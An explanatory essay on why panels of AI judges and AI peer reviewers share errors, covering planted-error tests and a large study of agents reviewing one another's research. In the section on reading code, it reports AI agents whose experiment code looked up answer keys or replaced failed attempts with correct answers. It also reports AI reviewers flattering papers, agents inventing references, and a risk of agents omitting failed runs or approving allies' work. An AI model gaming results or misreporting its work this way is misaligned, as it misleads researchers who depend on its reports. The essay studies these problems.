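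### Why ten reviewers can be worth three

Averaging several opinions removes errors only where the errors differ. Suppose ten reviewers score a paper, and each typically misses its real quality by one point. If their errors are independent, harsh scores partly cancel generous ones, and the average typically misses by about 0.32 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average typically misses by about 0.61 points, which makes the ten reviewers about as accurate as 2.7 independent ones.

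That number comes from a short derivation. If each reviewer's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of *n* scores has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*

The average of *m* independent scores has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers,

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which is the formula Liu and colleagues applied to debating agents. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 10/3.7, or 2.7. Adding reviewers can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand would be worth only 3.3.

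In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ, the average correlation between judges' errors, for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. ρ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

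The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, while its best member scored 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Giving better judges more weight hardly helped. People also share errors, but fewer. By the same measure, Kohli estimates that the human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

Other measurements give similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kind of task and still found only about two effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The last figure in the table comes from applying the formula to that paper's average correlation.

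| Study | Task | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Li, Yu and Li | Comparing sentences | 32 | not given | 2.0–2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Checking product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, though that range comes from other questions.

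When models get the same question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had guessed among three wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes doesn't identify which model is right.

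This is a problem for any ranking based on agreement, because agents can agree on a mistake as widely as on a true result. Better models may make it worse. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models had different designs and came from different companies.

### Common bias or hard questions?

Models might fail together on a question simply because it is hard, without sharing any particular misconception. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that difficulty explains most shared failure. Across 27,842 questions, models agreed far more than chance would predict, but after adjustment for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was about zero. Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main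 set of questions.

Kohli treats a question as hard if people disagreed about it, whereas Zinner's adjustment infers difficulty from how the models did. The adjustment would therefore count a question as hard if every model got it wrong, even if people find it easy. This could remove some of the shared misconceptions the adjustment was meant to reveal.

The explanation matters less than the result to someone relying on a panel. When each model usually gets a yes-or-no question wrong, taking a vote makes a wrong answer more likely, even if the models' errors are otherwise independent.

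Choosing judges that differ helps. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel beat each individual judge. Li, Yu and Li searched for better panels of five and seven judges. They found that replacing at most two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

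But the average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in one group failed together on 16 of 480 questions, far more often than that average would suggest. No vote or choice among those models' answers could have got these questions right.

### Eight reviewers for 1,404 papers

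Research papers are more complex than questions with fixed options because they can be wrong in many ways at once. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (December 2026), Wei and colleagues tested whether panels of models can review papers the way a conference committee does. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025, then compared the results with the human reviewers' records.

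Individually, the eight models gave scores that agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best. But together they scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. Their combined reviews missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

The models then went through the later stages of review, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and a senior reviewer decides. Their ratings became more similar, but their shared errors remained. Newsroom America's account of the study, *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), reports that after reading one another's reviews, the models agreed more with one another but no more with human reviewers. This matches the debates in which agents became more unanimous without becoming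 more accurate.

Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Discouraging conformity is close to telling agents to challenge their peers, so this is direct evidence, from a setting much like an agent forum, against relying on that instruction.

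All nine models that acted as the senior reviewer disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. This difference is weaker evidence against the AI reviews than it seems. The conference based its decisions on those same human reviews, so we should expect anyone who reads them to agree with it more often.

### Human ratings are not the truth

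All these comparisons treat human judgements as the standard, but human reviewers often disagree. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave some submissions to two separate committees. The organisers reported that the committees disagreed on about 23% of these papers, and that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In a 2017 study of mock grant panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found that discussion made ratings more similar within each panel but not between panels. Human ratings can therefore also converge without becoming more reliable. Given how often human reviewers disagree, a weakness that only an AI reviewer mentions may be real.

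Some researchers already consider AI reviews better than human ones. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, chosen because editors and authors thought them unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the biologist Heng Li (2026) objects that ChatGPT did some of the judging, and that models may prefer reviews that resemble their own. Former editors also judged the reviews, but Li thinks they hadn't read the papers closely enough to tell how deep the criticism went.

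Carnegie Mellon University's CMU Paper Reviewer project found that 82 to 86% of the points made by three AI reviewers were correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the lowest-rated one. The AI reviewers' points were more significant on average, but overlapped with one another far more than people's did.

These findings are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues. One AI review can be as good as a typical human review, or better, but a second and third AI review add much less than a second and third human review would. A journal might therefore lose nothing by replacing one of its three reviewers with a model, but it would lose most of the benefit of having three if it replaced them all.

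AI reviewers can also flatter. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems wrote the papers and did the first round of reviewing, used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewers. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers report that Gemini's average score was 4.23 out of 6 and GPT-5's was 2.30. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while a human expert suspected that it reported only the positive results. Organisers can correct this kind of generosity relatively easily by comparing the reviewers' scores and subtracting the difference, but the comparison won't reveal an error that all three reviewers share.

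### Finding planted errors

Researchers can test reviewers without relying on anyone's opinion by planting known errors in papers. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) added one serious flaw in methods or statistics to each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, then had four models review them. The models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

The same models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles. One model did so for every article, so its recommendations could not be used to tell sound papers from flawed ones. Some of the original articles may have deserved the criticism, since journals do publish flawed work.

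In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30.

Human reviewers find few planted errors too. In a 2008 study by Sara Schroter and colleagues, reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found an average of about three of the nine major errors in a test paper. These studies used different papers and errors, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, finding a third of the major errors is a low standard, and the better AI systems probably exceed it.

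Pooling helped more in Litvak's test than in the voting studies. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best system alone. Pooling helped more because Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, while a majority vote discards errors that only one or two judges notice. Collecting every objection is therefore better for finding faults than averaging the scores.

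Collecting every objection means that someone has to separate the real faults from the false alarms, which Litvak did not count. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows that models find this hard. When three models used a list of planted errors to judge whether a review had found one, the correlations between their verdicts were 0.90 to 0.93. When they judged whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was justified, they had no answer key and often disagreed about what counted as a fault, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58.

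All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's papers were ones where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, found the same weakness with eight faults that they planted in records of computer experiments. Where the fault left a contradiction in the record, such as two methods that had received unequal amounts of computing, 16 to 18 of the 18 AI judges flagged it. Only one judge noticed when a required file was missing, and only two noticed when the record did not state how the data had been divided.

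Even a better reviewer may not be able to tell when an agent has left out results. Suppose an agent plans 24 runs of an experiment, four fail, and it reports the average of the other 20. Another agent plans 20 runs and reports all of them. The two papers could be identical, so a reviewer who reads only the papers can't tell which agent left something out. Waks and Glocker propose that agents register their plans before they start, so that a program can compare each plan with what the agent did.

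### Reading the paper or running the code

The largest test of agents reviewing one another's research took place over twelve weeks in 2026. Maier, a computer scientist who described the study in November, reports that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them built on Claude models. The agents shared an archive and chat rooms, and wrote 936 studies with code and data. Most experiments used small language models so that other agents could check a result by rerunning the experiment.

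One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in total. Its referees read only the text. In one test, they received 16 drafts with a known flaw and the 16 corrected versions. They objected to the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions because those versions described the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

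Those figures make an objection on its own almost useless for telling whether a paper is broken. If half of all submissions are broken, 52% of the papers that draw the objection are broken (11 out of 21), compared with 45% of those that don't (5 out of 11). The system also penalizes honest authors, because an author who admits a limitation draws the same complaint as one who hides it.

Reading the code gave much clearer answers. When the referees stopped work because the journal had run out of credit, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found that all three programs did something different from what their papers claimed. One looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission,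 found that answers from the test had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Text reviews were still useful for deciding what to test. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into short programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones. So the referees had some sense of which faults were serious, but they were wrong to treat their objections as conclusive before anyone had tested them.

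Maier concludes that the agents were reliable when they compared numbers with output files, or claims with code, but much less reliable when they interpreted the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, which is a basic error because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Agents also mistook technical failures for discoveries. One plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Running the code again would not correct either mistake, because the agents had misinterpreted correct numbers.

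These figures come from one study, and some of the tests were small. Agents that shared blind spots with the authors also did much of the study's checking, as Maier notes. But the contrast between text and code fits the forums described earlier, where agents did best when an outside test scored their work.

### What does a citation show?

A citation could be better evidence than a review, because an agent that builds on a false result may waste its own work. But this holds only if the agent finds out that the result is false. If it cites a paper in passing, or uses it in a way that would succeed whether or not the paper is right, the citation shows only that the agent found the paper relevant.

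Agents are most likely to come across papers that appeared early and already have many citations. Suppose a false result gets three citations before a correct result on the same question comes out. Each later agent cites one of the two, with a probability proportional to the paper's citations plus one. The false paper has an 80% chance of getting the next citation, and its expected share of later citations stays at 80% however many agents follow. The share may drift up or down, but like the beliefs in Choi and colleagues' model of debate, it has no tendency to move towards the truth. After 95 more citations, the false paper would have about 79 of the 98 on average.

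Suppose that one agent in ten runs both experiments and cites the correct paper, while the rest keep copying. After the same 95 citations, the false paper would still have about 59 of the 98. If half of the agents ran the experiments, it would have about 17. Citations can track truth only to the extent that the citing agents check the results themselves.

No one appears to have tested whether agents' citations favour results that later hold up. The study of 936 agents comes closest. According to Maier, its chains of citations, in which one paper builds on another that builds on a third, were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. This gives little sign that the agents were picking out solid results and building on them step by step, though it doesn't show that the cited papers were false.

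The agents' citations also followed the rewards. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often. That was a good change, since negative results are useful, but it suggests that a different rule could have changed citations for the worse.

Displaying scores did more harm. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader and explored less. A leader that was ahead by luck would probably also collect the most citations. Research City's periodic conferences are meant to limit this crowding.

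Some citations refer to works that don't exist. At Agents4Science, a program searched the web for every reference in the 253 complete submissions. In 56% of the submissions, it couldn't match at least one reference to a real work. The search may have missed some obscure papers, but Bianchi and colleagues consider invented references a widespread problem. A forum that counts citations should at least check that the cited work exists and contains the claim.

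### Ranking by replication

The alternative is to rank a result by how often other agents have successfully reproduced it. A replication can fail even when the paper is popular, whereas agents face no penalty for citing or upvoting a paper that is wrong. Suppose half of all new results are true, a true result passes a replication 80% of the time, and a false one passes 5% of the time. After one success, the odds are 16 to 1 that the result is true. In the agents' journal, text-only review was far weaker evidence that a result was true.

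The number of attempts should count too. A paper with nine successes in ten attempts has better evidence behind it than a paper with one success in one attempt, even though its success rate is lower. A forum could start every paper with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as the Cairn service does for agents' reputations. The paper with nine successes would then score 0.83, and the paper with one would score 0.67. Untested papers would start at 0.5, and the forum could list them separately so that readers don't mistake a lack of attention for failure.

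Replicating a result by rerunning the author's program catches invented numbers and lucky runs, but it would have reproduced the 91.7% accuracy exactly, because the program would have used the same leaked answers. Reading the code catches tricks such as looking up the answers. To catch a subtler flaw, another agent has to write the experiment from scratch, following the paper's description and using new data where possible.

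Shared errors also affect replications. If three copies of one model rebuild an experiment and all make the same mistake in dividing the data, their agreement is little more evidence than a single attempt would be. Replications by different model families should therefore count for more. The forum should also assign replications at random, since agents that choose what to replicate could approve their allies' work.

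Replication also costs much more than a vote. The agents' journal paid less than four cents per review, while repeating an experiment can cost as much as the original. Even inexpensive checks take effort when agents produce many results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* estimates that its authors would need months to review what their agents wrote in a few weeks. They told the agents to verify results by proof or computation where possible, and a computer has checked proofs of several results. In mathematics, a forum can use such proofs instead of votes, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

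Elsewhere, a forum has to choose what to test first. The 276 criticisms suggest that it makes sense to start with text reviews, which take little computing, and then have agents spend computing time on the most serious doubts those reviews raise. Although a high citation count is weak evidence that a result is true, it is a good reason to test the result soon, because a false result does more harm when many papers depend on it.
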